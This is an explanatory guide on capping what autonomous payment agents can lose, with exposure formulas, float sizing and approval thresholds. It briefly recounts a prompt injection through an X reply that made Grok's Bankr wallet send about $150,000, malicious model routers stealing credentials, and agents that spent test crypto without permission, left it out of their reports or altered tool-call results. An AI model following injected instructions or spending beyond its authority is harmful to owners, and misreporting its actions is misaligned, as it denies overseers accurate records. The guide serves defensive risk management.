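# Limiting what an autonomous agent can lose: capital caps, spending limits and least authority

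## How an autonomous agent can lose its owner's money

An autonomous agent is software that chooses and carries out actions, including payments, without a person approving each one. Its owner is the person or firm whose money it can spend. Most agents now run on a large language model, which reads an instruction in ordinary language, plans how to carry it out, and calls other programs, known as tools, to search the web, place an order or send money.

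In *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort such systems into four levels. At level 0 the software only advises. At level 1 it carries out pre-approved kinds of transaction within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions. At level 2 it makes a broad range of payments within a policy that people review periodically. At level 3 people set only goals and constraints. Large losses that nobody approved become a serious possibility at levels 2 and 3. Owners accept this risk because approving each purchase is slow. An agent that waits for a click every time can't buy a thousand small data lookups overnight. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2025) attribute the appeal of agents that hold cryptocurrency to constant monitoring and faster execution than a human can manage.

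### Keys, wallets, stablecoins and x402

A private key is a long secret number that software uses to sign transactions. A blockchain (a ledger that many independent computers keep synchronized) accepts a payment that carries a valid signature from the account's key. The network cannot check who produced the signature or why, so anyone who holds the key, or can get its holder to sign, controls the money.

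A wallet is the software or service that keeps the key and signs with it; the coins are entries on the ledger. In a custodial wallet, a company keeps the key for the customer and can refuse to sign, so the owner can add another check at that point. Mao and colleagues use "digital wallet" more broadly, to include stored-value accounts and payment credentials delegated to the agent. The broader definition is sensible because an agent with a card number can fail in most of the same ways.

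A stablecoin is a blockchain token whose issuer aims to keep its price equal to that of an ordinary currency, usually the US dollar. This makes it convenient for software that compares prices. Agents often pay in USDC, a stablecoin issued by Circle.

x402 is a protocol, initiated by the crypto exchange Coinbase, for paying per web request. It takes its name from status code 402, "Payment Required", which has been in the web's basic protocol since the 1990s and which hardly anyone used. Base, a blockchain network built on top of Ethereum, describes the exchange from the agent's side. The agent sends an ordinary request; the server answers with code 402 and a header that states the price, the token and the network; the agent pays. The server then returns the data along with the settlement details, according to Coinbase's documentation. Sellers can charge a fixed price or, Coinbase adds, have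 the buyer authorise a maximum and collect only what the service used. Circle points out that x402 is a way of negotiating a payment and does not itself move money.

No person has to approve that exchange, so any limit has to come from the wallet, the account behind it or a check that must pass before the key can be used.

### Five routes to loss

Money can leave by at least five routes:

- A mistake: an agent named Lobstar Wilde set out to give a stranger about $320 in tokens and sent its entire holding of them.
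- Manipulation by an outsider: a crafted reply on X led Grok, xAI's chatbot, to order about $150,000 in tokens out of a wallet tied to its account, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.
- A stolen key or credential: a malicious intermediary between an agent and its language model took Ether, Ethereum's currency, from a researcher's wallet, as Frances, in *Researchers Warn Malicious AI Agent Routers Can Steal Crypto*, reports.
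- Runaway repetition: attackers can set off chains of tool calls that raise the cost of a query up to 658 times, according to Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026), though a faulty retry loop could run up a bill with no attacker at all.
- Poor purchases within the rules: Kevin Xu, who heads a company called Alpha AI, gave an agent a portfolio and told it to earn $1 million, and it worked through 25 strategies and lost all the money, the news site ForkLog reports.

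The Grok theft went through Bankr, a service that carries out crypto trades from plain-language instructions. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. The attacker first gave Grok's wallet a membership token, which switched on Bankr's full set of transfer tools, and then posted the reply. Bankr signed a transfer of three billion DRB tokens, then worth about $174,000. An earlier version of Bankr's agent had blocked replies from Grok to stop one language model from passing hostile instructions to another, but the block was lost when the agent was rewritten.

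The intermediaries in Frances's report are routers, services that forward an agent's requests to one of several model providers and can read and alter everything that passes through them. Researchers at the University of California tested 428 routers. Nine injected malicious code into tool calls, and 17 accessed the researchers' decoy cloud credentials. The team got 400 free from public community channels and bought only 28, so the rates may not apply to established commercial services. The one theft still shows that an owner can lose money through a supplier without any fault in the agent or the wallet.

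After a loss it can be hard to tell how the money was taken. In May 2026 an attacker got into 14 Bankr wallets, and Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* reports two explanations. One victim, Austen Allred, saw no sign of a strange login to his account, which suggested stolen private keys. Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, thought the attacker had manipulated the agent through its trust in Grok. An owner choosing limits in advance knows even less than an investigator does afterwards, which seems a good argument for limits that apply whatever the cause of the payment.

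### Lobstar Wilde, February 2026

Lobstar Wilde's failure is unusually well documented because its builder published a technical account. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, ran the agent on OpenClaw, an open-source framework. On 20 February he announced that he had given it a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. It also had an account on X and access to trading protocols. Press reports say it was told to turn the $50,000 into $1 million and make no mistakes. But in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash, Pash recalls telling it to be itself and have fun.

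Strangers then created a token named after the agent, LOBSTAR. They sent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens, to the agent's wallet and arranged for the wallet to receive trading fees. When someone on X begged for money, the agent would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send it to them and post a cutting remark.

On 22 February Pash found that the agent had done nothing for over six hours. A tool call whose name exceeded 200 characters had got into the transcript, and the model provider rejected every request that contained it. OpenClaw has the agent save important facts to disk before a long conversation is compressed, but this step runs when the conversation nears its maximum length, and a crash doesn't trigger it. Pash had to start a new session, which kept the files on disk but lost whatever existed only in the conversation, including the fact that the wallet already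 held 52 million tokens. When he told the agent to catch up by reading its old logs, it recovered the habit of giving tokens away but not the wallet's balance.

A user called treasure David then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 of LOBSTAR and checked its balance only after the purchase. It treated all 52 million tokens in the balance as the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

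HodlFM reports a rival explanation from an X user called Branch, who proposed that the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens and had misplaced the decimal point by three digits. This fits the size of the intended gift fairly well, but by itself it doesn't explain why a number a thousand times too large happened to match everything in the wallet. Pash's account does explain the match, and he had the logs. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt, which HodlFM says nobody has confirmed.

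Reports of the transfer's value differ by more than a factor of ten. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* has the fullest press account of the sale.

| Figure | What it measures | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| About $40,000 | Cash the recipient got by selling within about 15 minutes | SolanaFloor, ForkLog, HodlFM |
| About $250,000 | All the tokens at a price near the time of transfer | ForkLog, and the agent's own post |
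| $440,000 to $442,000 | All the tokens at a higher price, whose timing is in dispute | ForkLog (later price); SolanaFloor and HodlFM (price at transfer) |
| About $450,000 | The builder's estimate | pashpashpash |

The larger figures multiply the number of tokens by the latest token price. For 52.4 million tokens, a total of $250,000 implies a price of about half a cent each, and $442,000 implies about 0.84 cents. ForkLog's reading of the higher figure looks more likely, because HodlFM reported that the value of the LOBSTAR supply fell to around $600,000 when the recipient sold and then rebounded above $8 million. At $8 million, 5% of the supply would be worth $400,000.

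The sale brought in so much less because the latest price applies only to a small trade. LOBSTAR had few buyers, so each batch of tokens sold pushed down the price of the next, and the average came to under a tenth of a cent. Nobody could have sold the holding for $250,000 that afternoon, and $40,000 is probably the fairest estimate of what the owner could have got from a quick sale. Pash had paid for almost none of the tokens, and the attention brought in enough trading fees that the wallet soon held over $300,000.

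He came out ahead, but by luck. He had put in $50,000, and by the higher valuations the agent gave away five to nine times that in one payment. Once strangers could add to the wallet, the starting capital no longer limited how much the agent could lose.

### How this differs from an employee with a company card

An employee with a company card can also misread an amount, fall for a con or lose the card. But a person takes minutes to make a purchase, and most people asked for $320 would hesitate before sending a quarter of a million dollars. An agent can pay as fast as its software can sign a transaction. Treasure David had sold the tokens 15 minutes after they arrived, and in the Grok case the attacker's X profile vanished within minutes of the transfer. An owner who read the alert an hour later would have been too late in both cases.

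People also stop when the working day ends, or when they start to wonder why they are buying the same item for the fortieth time. An agent has no such stopping point unless somebody builds one, and its output may not show that anything is wrong. In the attack that Tech Times describes, costs multiplied while the task still succeeded.

The owner also can't rely on the agent's own report of what it spent. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of a break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, the investigators found agents altering what their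 tool calls returned. Hua and colleagues conclude that an agent's own account is not sufficient evidence for settling an insurance claim. The record of spending has to come from a source the agent can't edit, such as the wallet provider or the ledger.

Money that an agent loses on a blockchain is hard to recover. Banks and card networks can often reverse a payment that went to the wrong recipient, but Marino and Juels explain that a blockchain has no central party that could do this, and a transaction is permanent once the network's computers have agreed on it. They allow some exceptions. Stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, and exchanges and custodial wallets can block funds that pass through them, but a thief who knows this can use other tokens and cash out elsewhere. In the Grok case, about 80% of the money was returned, but according to a group of DRB holders, the attacker offered to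 return it only after they had obtained his personal details. The customer generally bears any loss that isn't recovered, judging by the terms of the retail platforms that now offer trading agents.

### What an owner can set in advance

Before the agent makes its first payment, the owner can decide how much money it holds, how fast it can spend and what it may do. Some retail products already offer all of these as settings. A review by the comparison site Finder, carried by Boston 25 News, found that Coinbase for Agents puts the agent in an isolated sub-account where the user sets capital limits and trade-size caps and chooses which assets it may trade. Webull connects agents to the customer's main brokerage account and describes no separate sub-account in its disclosures.

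The same review argues that precautions of this kind would not have stopped Lobstar Wilde, partly because the mistake happened in seconds. This is true of alerts and activity feeds, which a person reads after the payment has gone, but it seems wrong about limits. A wallet that checked each transfer before signing and refused any worth more than $500 would have blocked the gift however fast the agent acted. The owner would also need an hourly or daily limit, since 500 transfers of $500 still add up to $250,000. A $50,000 cap on holdings would have worked only if something had moved the strangers' tokens out of the agent's reach as they arrived. Letting the agent pay only approved addresses, a simple case of giving a program no more authority than its task needs, would have prevented the loss completely, but it would also have prevented the gifts to strangers that had made Lobstar Wilde worth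 watching.

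## Working out the most that can be lost

An owner can calculate exposure, the most that can go before somebody stops the agent, before handing over any money. The starting deposit is a poor guide, as Lobstar Wilde showed by giving away far more than the $50,000 its builder had put in. The calculation needs a list of everything the agent can reach and one inequality:

loss ≤ min(B, b + rT) + U

- B is the reachable balance: what the agent holds, plus whatever can flow in automatically while it spends.
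- b is the amount that can go at once under the spending limit.
- r is the rate at which the limit renews.
- T is the time to stop, from the first bad payment until no further payment can go out.
- U is the total of obligations that no balance bounds, such as credit, leverage, usage bills and contracts the agent can accept.

The first term is the smaller of two amounts because the agent can't lose more money than its wallet holds, or lose it faster than its spending limit allows. If the agent has no spending limit, the first term is B. U is added because a bill can keep growing after the wallet is empty.

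Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give a similar bound. They give an agent a budget for holding extra permissions and show that it can use at most the starting budget, plus the refill rate times the length of the period, plus any top-ups the owner approves. The budget measures permissions held over time, but they note that the bound works for any metered budget. Two conditions on the bound also matter for money. Every route by which the agent can act must pass through the component that counts usage, which they consider their most demanding assumption. The agent can also keep using a credential until its cancellation takes effect, so an owner should include that delay in T.

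### Listing what the agent can reach

Starting from credentials is easier than starting from accounts. For each key, password, card number and login the agent can reach, the owner writes down what a hostile stranger could spend with it. The list should cover balances, credit lines, token approvals (standing rights to take tokens from an account, often for an unlimited amount) and every service that bills by use. Each entry should state the amount, the source of any refill, the limit that covers it, and how long it would take to shut off.

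Some payment methods commit money before it visibly leaves. Mao and colleagues describe sessions in the Machine Payments Protocol, a standard from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, in which the agent puts money into escrow and signs a voucher each time it uses the service. The cautious course is to count the whole deposit as a possible loss, since a seller may still hold signed vouchers when the owner shuts the agent down.

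The owner then groups the entries by the limit that covers them, applies the formula to each group and adds the results. A wallet's daily limit doesn't cover a card number saved in a browser the agent can use, so the card belongs in a separate group.

A limit belongs in the calculation only if something enforces it. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes a spend alert, which sends a notification while traffic continues, from a hard limit, which makes further requests fail. An alert doesn't change b or r, although it may shorten T. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) points out that a ceiling on each payment isn't enough either. With a $500 ceiling per payment and no daily limit, b is effectively the whole balance.

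T is probably the number owners most often set too low, because it includes the time before anyone notices. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a customer says the billing dashboard still showed nothing after about 37,000 reais had been charged to his father's card. He puts the delay in the billing data at roughly 32 hours.

### A wallet with $1,000 in it

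Suppose an agent's wallet holds $1,000 and can refill from a $50,000 account. The wallet's spending limit allows $500 at once and renews at $500 a day. The agent goes wrong at 9 p.m. on a Friday, and the owner cuts it off at 9 a.m. on Monday, so T is 60 hours, or 2.5 days. The agent has no credit or bills for now, so U is zero.

The limit allows 500 + 500 × 2.5 = $1,750 over the weekend. (This assumes that it renews continuously; a $500 limit that resets at midnight would allow $2,000, because the 60 hours touch four calendar days.)

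| Settings | B | b + rT | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ups off, limit on | $1,000 | $1,750 | $1,000 |
| Top-ups on, limit on | $51,000 | $1,750 | $1,750 |
| Top-ups on, no limit | $51,000 | No bound | $51,000 |

With top-ups off, the owner can't lose more than the $1,000 balance, even if they are away for a month. The spending limit reduces the loss only if somebody stops the agent within the first day, because the limit lets the agent lose the full $1,000 within 24 hours.

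With top-ups on, the exposure depends on how quickly somebody reacts. It reaches $4,000 after a week and the whole $51,000 after 101 days. The owner is also relying on a single control, so if the limit has a bug or the agent gets around it, the loss can jump from $1,750 to $51,000.

### How automatic top-ups defeat a cap

Top-ups are useful because an agent that runs out of money mid-job stops working. Many owners will have them on without having thought about it. According to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, auto-reload is on by default when a customer first buys credit for the company's API, the paid interface through which software uses its models. Google's *Billing*, the equivalent guide for its Gemini models, recommends turning auto-reload on to avoid interruptions.

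Both companies let customers set a monthly maximum on automatic reloads, which is a reasonable compromise. If the owner in the example allowed $200 of top-ups a month, B would be $1,200, or $1,400 if the bad weekend spanned the end of a month. OpenAI warns that the maximum limits only automatic purchases, not the use of credit already in the account. At both companies, credit that someone buys by hand doesn't count towards the maximum.

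An agent with a separate account can also lose more than that account's balance. Base's *What are Sub Accounts?* describes a feature that lets a sub-account draw on its parent when its own balance is too low, and that can set up a continuing permission for later transactions. Business banking has an older version of this arrangement. In an example from Priority Commerce's *Target Balance Account (TBA)*, a subsidiary's empty account pays out $18,000, and the provider covers the payment by placing a hold on the $40,000 in the master account, so an owner who checked only the subsidiary's balance would wrongly put the exposure at zero.

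Disabling automatic top-ups may not stop them. The business messaging provider 360dialog says in *Payment management* that a balance below zero may trigger an automatic top-up under the last saved settings, even after the customer has disabled top-ups. Unless the provider's terms rule this out, it is safer to include the account that funds the wallet in B.

### Bills, credit and contracts

A prepaid balance doesn't strictly cap a usage bill, because the provider has to measure the usage before it can cut the customer off. OpenAI warns customers that usage during this delay can take the balance below zero, and it deducts the debt from their next purchase. The overrun should usually be small, but a developer's forum post, *$563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account*, describes an OpenClaw agent that ran up the debt while the API was returning quota-exhausted errors. The figures are the developer's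 own.

One prepaid balance may also serve several products. DigitalOcean's *How to Manage Serverless Inference Prepayment* explains that when a customer's general account balance reaches zero, the company stops prepaid AI use but leaves the customer's virtual servers running. An agent that can start servers can therefore keep adding to the bill after its AI credit runs out.

Google also sets a monthly cap on each billing account and raises it as the customer spends more. The cap is $2,000 at the second tier and between $20,000 and $100,000 at the third. An account can reach the third tier once it has paid $1,000 and 30 days have passed since its first payment. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) presents the automatic increase as a convenience for growing customers, but it can also help an attacker.

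Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, had set a budget alert at A$10 when somebody found an application he had published months earlier and sent it more than 60,000 requests. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that Google moved his account to the higher tier during the attack, as the spending crossed $1,000. By the time he saw the alert, Google had charged A$10,000 to his card, and it charged another A$15,000 while he was talking to support. Google appears to have waived the bill of A$25,672.86, but an owner can't count on a waiver.

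For a usage bill, U should be the hard cap the customer has set, plus what the agent can spend before the provider enforces it. Stephen and Babar put the lag on Google's project caps at about ten minutes and say that customers pay for the overrun. Google's guide adds that long agent sessions may exceed the cap. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* describes another theft, in which that sum built up in 48 hours on an account that normally spent $180 a month. At that rate, a ten-minute lag would add about $290, which is tolerable. Customers who haven't set a cap should use the cap for the highest tier the account could reach.

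If the agent in the example also had a model account with a hard cap of $200 a month, its exposure with top-ups on would rise from $1,750 to $1,950, plus the overrun. It would be $2,150 if the weekend ran across two billing months.

Contracts and credit can make U much larger than the balance. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, uses the ability to create or discharge obligations as the boundary of agent finance, which seems the right test for this part of the list. If an agent with an empty wallet can accept a 12-month subscription at $400 a month, its U is $4,800. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) defines an agent's whole exposure as a sum over its active contracts.

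For some financial positions, U has no maximum. An agent that sells a call option on shares it doesn't own must cover the loss however far the share price rises. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined 26 systems in which language models trade options and found that 17 could execute trades without a mandatory human step and 13 could incur unlimited losses. For those 13, the formula has no finite answer, whatever the account balance. The owner has to remove the permission to open such positions or find a broker that blocks them.

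The items that owners are most likely to miss often leave traces in ordinary records:

| Item | How it shows up | Change to the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-reload left on | Repeated card charges of the same size; a balance that never runs down | Add the funding account to B |
| A parent account that covers shortfalls | A payment larger than the sub-account's balance succeeds | Add the parent's balance to B |
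| Money from strangers | The balance exceeds the owner's deposits | Recount B after each receipt |
| An old token approval | Tokens leave without the agent signing a new payment | Count the approved amount outside the wallet's limit |
| An alert mistaken for a limit | A warning arrives and charges continue | Drop b + rT |
| A cap that the provider raises | The account page shows a higher tier | Use the highest reachable cap in U |
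| Late billing data | The card shows charges that the dashboard doesn't | Add the delay to T |
| Services that outlast the agent | Bills continue after the agent has stopped | Add them to U |

### Adding up a fleet

Twenty agents with the same wallet settings and top-ups turned on could lose up to 20 × $1,750 = $35,000 if one flaw can hit them all over the same weekend. No wallet would exceed its limit, and an owner who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

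Adding up each agent's maximum loss is the right method whenever the agents share something that can fail, such as the model, the instructions, a supplier, the store that holds their keys or a web page they all read. Twenty copies of one agent usually share most of these.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a fleet of 50 purchasing agents, each with a $50,000 ceiling per order and a limit on how often it could buy. The firm could tolerate $250,000 of loss exposure in a day. When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy at once, every order passed its own check, but the fleet's total exposure exceeded the firm's tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that amount. A fleet of ten agents stayed within the tolerance, while a fleet of a thousand reached about $12 million, or 48 times the tolerance.

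A simulation in which agents respond to the same alert will produce correlated losses, so Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also looked at records of agents in two public benchmarks. In one, agents working on different tasks came across the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of them took the same outside action in response, and the lowest figure for any instruction was 48%. If the wallets in the example failed together at about the average rate, 17 of the 20 would fail and the loss could reach $29,750. The benchmark agents weren't spending real money, but the result makes it hard to defend treating copies as independent.

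In the simulation, a budget shared by all 50 agents and checked before each purchase kept the fleet's losses to about half the tolerance. It allowed all the routine buying before the alert but only 14% of the purchases the alert triggered, some of which the firm would presumably have wanted. Halting the fleet once losses reached the tolerance worked nearly as well when loss data arrived instantly. When the data arrived late, with a delay as long as the burst of buying, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance.

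### Quoted value and money lost

For dollars or a sound stablecoin, the loss equals the balance. For any other asset, B depends on a price, and a quick sale may bring in far less than the quoted value, as it did with Lobstar Wilde's tokens. If the owner would have sold the tokens, the loss is only what the sale would have brought in. But an owner who has to replace them, perhaps because they belonged to a customer, could pay more than the quoted value, since a large purchase pushes the price up. The exposure figure should use whichever price the owner would face, and should be updated when the market moves.

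A buyer can sometimes cancel an order or resell what was bought, so Mohammadi and Bindschaedler separate an order's face value from its residual loss, which is what remains after refunds and other recovery. In the simulation, buyers recover 75% of the face value on average, so the mean loss on a $10,000 order is $2,500. The 95th percentile loss, which only one order in twenty exceeds, is $5,200.

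These discounts are least reliable when the owner most needs them. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler made the shared price alert also cut average recovery from 75% to 25%, the fleet exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs while its accounts still showed it within budget. A supplier that takes back one unwanted order may refuse fifty on the same afternoon. It seems safer to calculate the worst case at face value, unless someone who can afford to pay is contractually bound to refund the money.

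### Worst case and expected loss

Exposure is the worst-case loss, regardless of how likely it is. Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. If the wallet in the example had a 2% chance each year of losing its full exposure, and no other way to lose money, its expected loss would be $35 a year with the limit and $1,020 without it.

Expected loss helps an owner decide whether the agent is worth running and what to pay for insurance or better controls. If the agent saves $2,000 a year, it comes out ahead on average even without a limit. The owner should use the worst case to decide how much to put within the agent's reach. An owner who would be ruined by losing $51,000 should not take that risk for an average gain of $980 a year.

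A fleet of twenty agents shows why an owner needs both numbers. Its expected loss is 20 × $35 = $700 a year, whether or not the agents share a flaw. If a shared flaw is the only danger, the owner has a 2% chance each year of losing $35,000 at once. If the agents fail independently, the chance that all twenty fail in the same year is effectively zero.

The 2% is an invented figure, and real ones are hard to get. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the largest number of attempts an agent can have while the overall chance of losing control stays below a chosen tolerance. The formula uses estimates of the chance of losing control on each attempt and the chance that the run ends on that attempt for any reason. With estimates of 0.1% and 10%, and a tolerance of 0.5%, it allows six attempts. If the true chance of losing control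 on each attempt is 0.2%, it allows only two. The paper calls its result a bound conditional on the model, "not a guarantee". The $1,750 doesn't depend on an estimate of how often agents fail, but it holds only if the limit works, the list is complete and somebody stops the agent within 60 hours.

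## Choosing how much money the agent holds

The $1,000 in the example wallet was arbitrary, but an owner need not guess how large to make the float, which is the working balance that the agent draws down and somebody refills. If a person makes every refill by hand and no other money flows in, the float is also the capital cap, because the agent never controls more than that at one time. A smaller float puts less at risk but needs more refills, and each one takes somebody's time and may leave the agent waiting. Gong describes agent finance in general as a trade-off between the gains from automation and the costs of trust, and an owner choosing a float can put dollar figures on both.

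### What agents usually pay

Most agent payments are very small. Keyrock, a crypto trading firm that worked with Coinbase and two other companies in the business, looked at 176 million x402 payments and found a median between 1 and 10 cents. About 76% were below 30 cents, which is roughly the fixed fee on a card payment.

Averages are higher because a few large payments pull them up, and the published averages disagree. Anchorage Digital, a crypto bank that wants to hold agents' accounts, gives 31 cents in *Who Banks the Agents?*, but the paper's totals ($73 million over 176 million payments) work out at about 41 cents. Hodge, of the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, reports $52.7 million over 198.9 million payments, or 26 cents each. Visa (2026) describes the average as a fraction of a cent, but its adjusted total of $15 million over 109.6 million payments works out at 14 cents. All these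 figures are for x402, which suits small purchases. Agents that pay by card probably spend more at a time.

Anchorage Digital describes a hypothetical research agent that pays for data and computing as it goes and occasionally buys something much larger, such as a $40,000 annual licence for a dataset. A float big enough for the licence would cover nearly 100,000 ordinary payments of 41 cents each. It makes more sense to have a person approve the licence and size the float for everything else.

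### The cheapest float

In 1952 the economist William Baumol worked out how much cash to keep on hand when spending is steady, each withdrawal has a fixed cost, and cash earns no interest. The same calculation works for an agent's wallet if the owner adds the risk of losing the balance:

- F is the float, which the owner restores each time it runs out.
- D is the agent's yearly spending.
- K is the cost of one manual top-up, mostly somebody's time.
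- i is the yearly cost of idle capital, such as lost interest.
- λ is the yearly rate of compromise, the average number of times a year that a theft or mistake empties the wallet.

The agent needs D/F top-ups a year, which cost KD/F. Its balance falls steadily from F to zero and so averages F/2. Idle money therefore costs iF/2 a year. A compromise at a random moment takes F/2 on average, so the expected loss is λF/2 a year. Adding these up gives:

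yearly cost = KD/F + (λ + i)F/2

An extra dollar of float saves KD/F² in top-ups and adds (λ + i)/2 in expected losses and idle money. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives the best float:

F* = √(2KD/(λ + i))

Suppose the agent spends $120,000 a year, or about $329 a day. A top-up costs $5, for five minutes of work by someone paid $60 an hour. Idle capital costs 5% a year, and the owner expects a compromise once every two years, so λ is 0.5. The best float is √(1,200,000/0.55), or about $1,477, and it lasts four and a half days.

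| Float | Top-ups a year | Cost of top-ups | Expected loss | Idle capital | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1,200 | $6,000 | $25 | $3 | $6,028 |
| $1,477 | 81 | $406 | $369 | $37 | $812 |
| $10,000 | 12 | $60 | $2,500 | $250 | $2,810 |

Any round number between $1,000 and $2,000 is close enough to the best float of $1,477. A $1,000 float costs $875 a year and a $2,000 float costs $850. Even doubling or halving the best float adds only 25% to the yearly cost.

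Accounting for the risk of compromise makes the float much smaller. Baumol's original formula, which treats idle capital as the only cost of holding money, gives a float of $4,899. With automatic top-ups off, the smaller float also keeps the worst-case loss below the $1,750 in the earlier weekend example.

An owner can save more by making top-ups quicker than by fine-tuning the float. If somebody could check the agent's recent purchases and refill the wallet from a phone in 30 seconds, K would be about $0.50, the best float would drop to $467, and the yearly cost would drop to $257. The saving depends on the person checking the purchases, because somebody who approves top-ups by reflex will refill a wallet that a thief has just emptied, which is no safer than automatic top-ups.

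### Where the formula goes wrong

The value of λ is a guess, like the 2% in the earlier expected-loss example, but the best float isn't very sensitive to it. If λ were ten times lower, at 0.05, the best float would rise only to about $3,464.

The owner can also calculate the cost of guessing the rate wrong. Someone who assumes 0.5 when the true rate is 0.05 will keep too little in the wallet and pay $480 a year instead of $346. Someone who assumes 0.05 when the true rate is 0.5 will keep too much and pay $1,126 instead of $812. Both overpay by 39%, but underestimating the rate costs more in dollars, so it seems better to overestimate it.

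The formula treats λ, the rate of compromise, as fixed, but larger balances attract attackers. On a public blockchain, anyone can see what each wallet holds and choose the ones worth robbing. If λ rose in proportion to the float, reaching 0.5 at $1,500, the best float would be about $1,190. A thief might also wait for a refill and take the whole float, rather than the average balance of half the float. If λ stayed at 0.5, this would cut the best float to about $1,069 and raise the yearly cost to $1,122. Both effects are modest, but they favour holding less.

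Spending is rarely steady, and an agent that runs out of money at 9 p.m. on a Friday may sit idle until Monday morning, leaving about $822 of purchases unmade. Keeping an extra $822 in the wallet as a reserve would add $452 a year in expected losses and idle capital and raise the exposure to $2,299. Topping up every Friday afternoon would cost at most $260 a year and leave the exposure unchanged. If delays are expensive, the cost of a top-up, K, should include them. At $50 a top-up, the best float is $4,671.

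The formula's most serious problem is that it minimises an average. An owner who can't afford to lose more than $500 should have the agent hold $500, whatever the formula gives. This costs $1,338 a year, about $525 more than the optimum, but it keeps each loss small enough for the owner to survive. There can also be more than one loss in a year. If λ is 0.5 and compromises arrive independently, about 9% of years would have at least two.

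If all the agents in a fleet could fail at once, the owner divides the total loss they can bear by the number of agents. An owner who can bear to lose $10,000 and runs twenty agents gives each one $500.

### Which payments a person should approve

An approval threshold is the amount above which a person must approve a payment before it goes through. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments: 950 of $0.40, 45 of $20 and 5 of $400. They total $3,280, most of it from the five $400 payments.

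| Threshold | Payments sent to a person | Share of the value |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 5 | 61% |
| $10 | 50 | 88% |
| $0.30 | 1,000 | 100% |

Lowering the threshold for checking payments from $50 to $10 creates ten times as much work and covers another 27% of the value. If each check takes two minutes and costs $2, it adds 0.5% to the price of a $400 payment and 10% to that of a $20 payment. Checking a $0.40 payment costs five times as much as the purchase.

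A check is worth making when the payment amount, multiplied by the chance that the payment is bad and the chance that the reviewer would catch it, exceeds the cost of checking. If a check costs $2, 5% of payments are bad and the reviewer catches 80% of those, the break-even amount is $2/(0.05 × 0.8) = $50. If only 1% are bad and the reviewer catches half, it is $400. These percentages are as hard to know as λ, so the distribution of past payments is probably a better guide to setting the threshold. In this example, no payments fall between $20 and $400, so any threshold in that range sends the same five payments to a person.

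Approval thresholds can also shrink the float. If the owner pays for approved purchases from the main account, the wallet needs to cover only the rest. With $120,000 of purchases a year and the same mix of payments, a $50 threshold leaves about $46,800 for the agent to spend without approval, and the best float falls from $1,477 to $923. The owner would make 183 approvals a year at a cost of $366, bringing the total yearly cost, including top-ups and expected losses, to $873. For $61 a year more than with no threshold, the owner would have much less money exposed and would check every large purchase. A $10 threshold would cut the float to $503, but its 1,829 approvals would cost $3,659 a year.

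An attacker who knows the approval threshold can split a large payment into smaller ones, so the owner also needs a limit on spending per period. People also approve payments they shouldn't. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, counts 248,070 cases in 2025 in which criminals tricked customers into sending the money themselves. The customers lost £576.4 million, about £2,300 per case. An agent deceived by a false invoice will repeat its false details to the person approving the payment, so the approval request should show the payee and the price from a source other than the agent.

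### The UK contactless card limit

Contactless cards in Britain have an approval threshold. The cardholder can tap to pay up to a limit, but has to enter a PIN above it. The limit was £10 when the cards arrived in 2007, according to Computer Weekly's *UK contactless card payment limits could be unlimited*. It had reached £30 by early 2020, and the industry raised it to £45 that April, early in the pandemic, according to the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The consumer organisation Which? (2021) reported that the £100 limit took effect on 15 October 2021.

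Fraud fell as a share of contactless spending over the same period. The 2019 and 2022 rates come from a Treasury answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. The early 2020 figure comes from Which?, and the latest comes from the FCA's *Proposed contactless changes could increase convenience for consumers* (2025), which uses UK Finance data.

| Period | Limit for one payment | Fraud per £100 spent |
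|---|---|---|
| First half of 2019 | £30 | 2.7p |
| Early 2020 | £30, then £45 from April | Under 2p |
| First half of 2022 | £100 | 1.5p |
| UK Finance's 2025 report | £100 | About 1.3p |

The early 2020 figure covers a period too close to the April increase to show the effect of the £45 limit. The 2022 figure may be slightly high, since the totals in the Treasury answer (£15.4 million of fraud on £117 billion of spending) work out at 1.3p per £100 spent.

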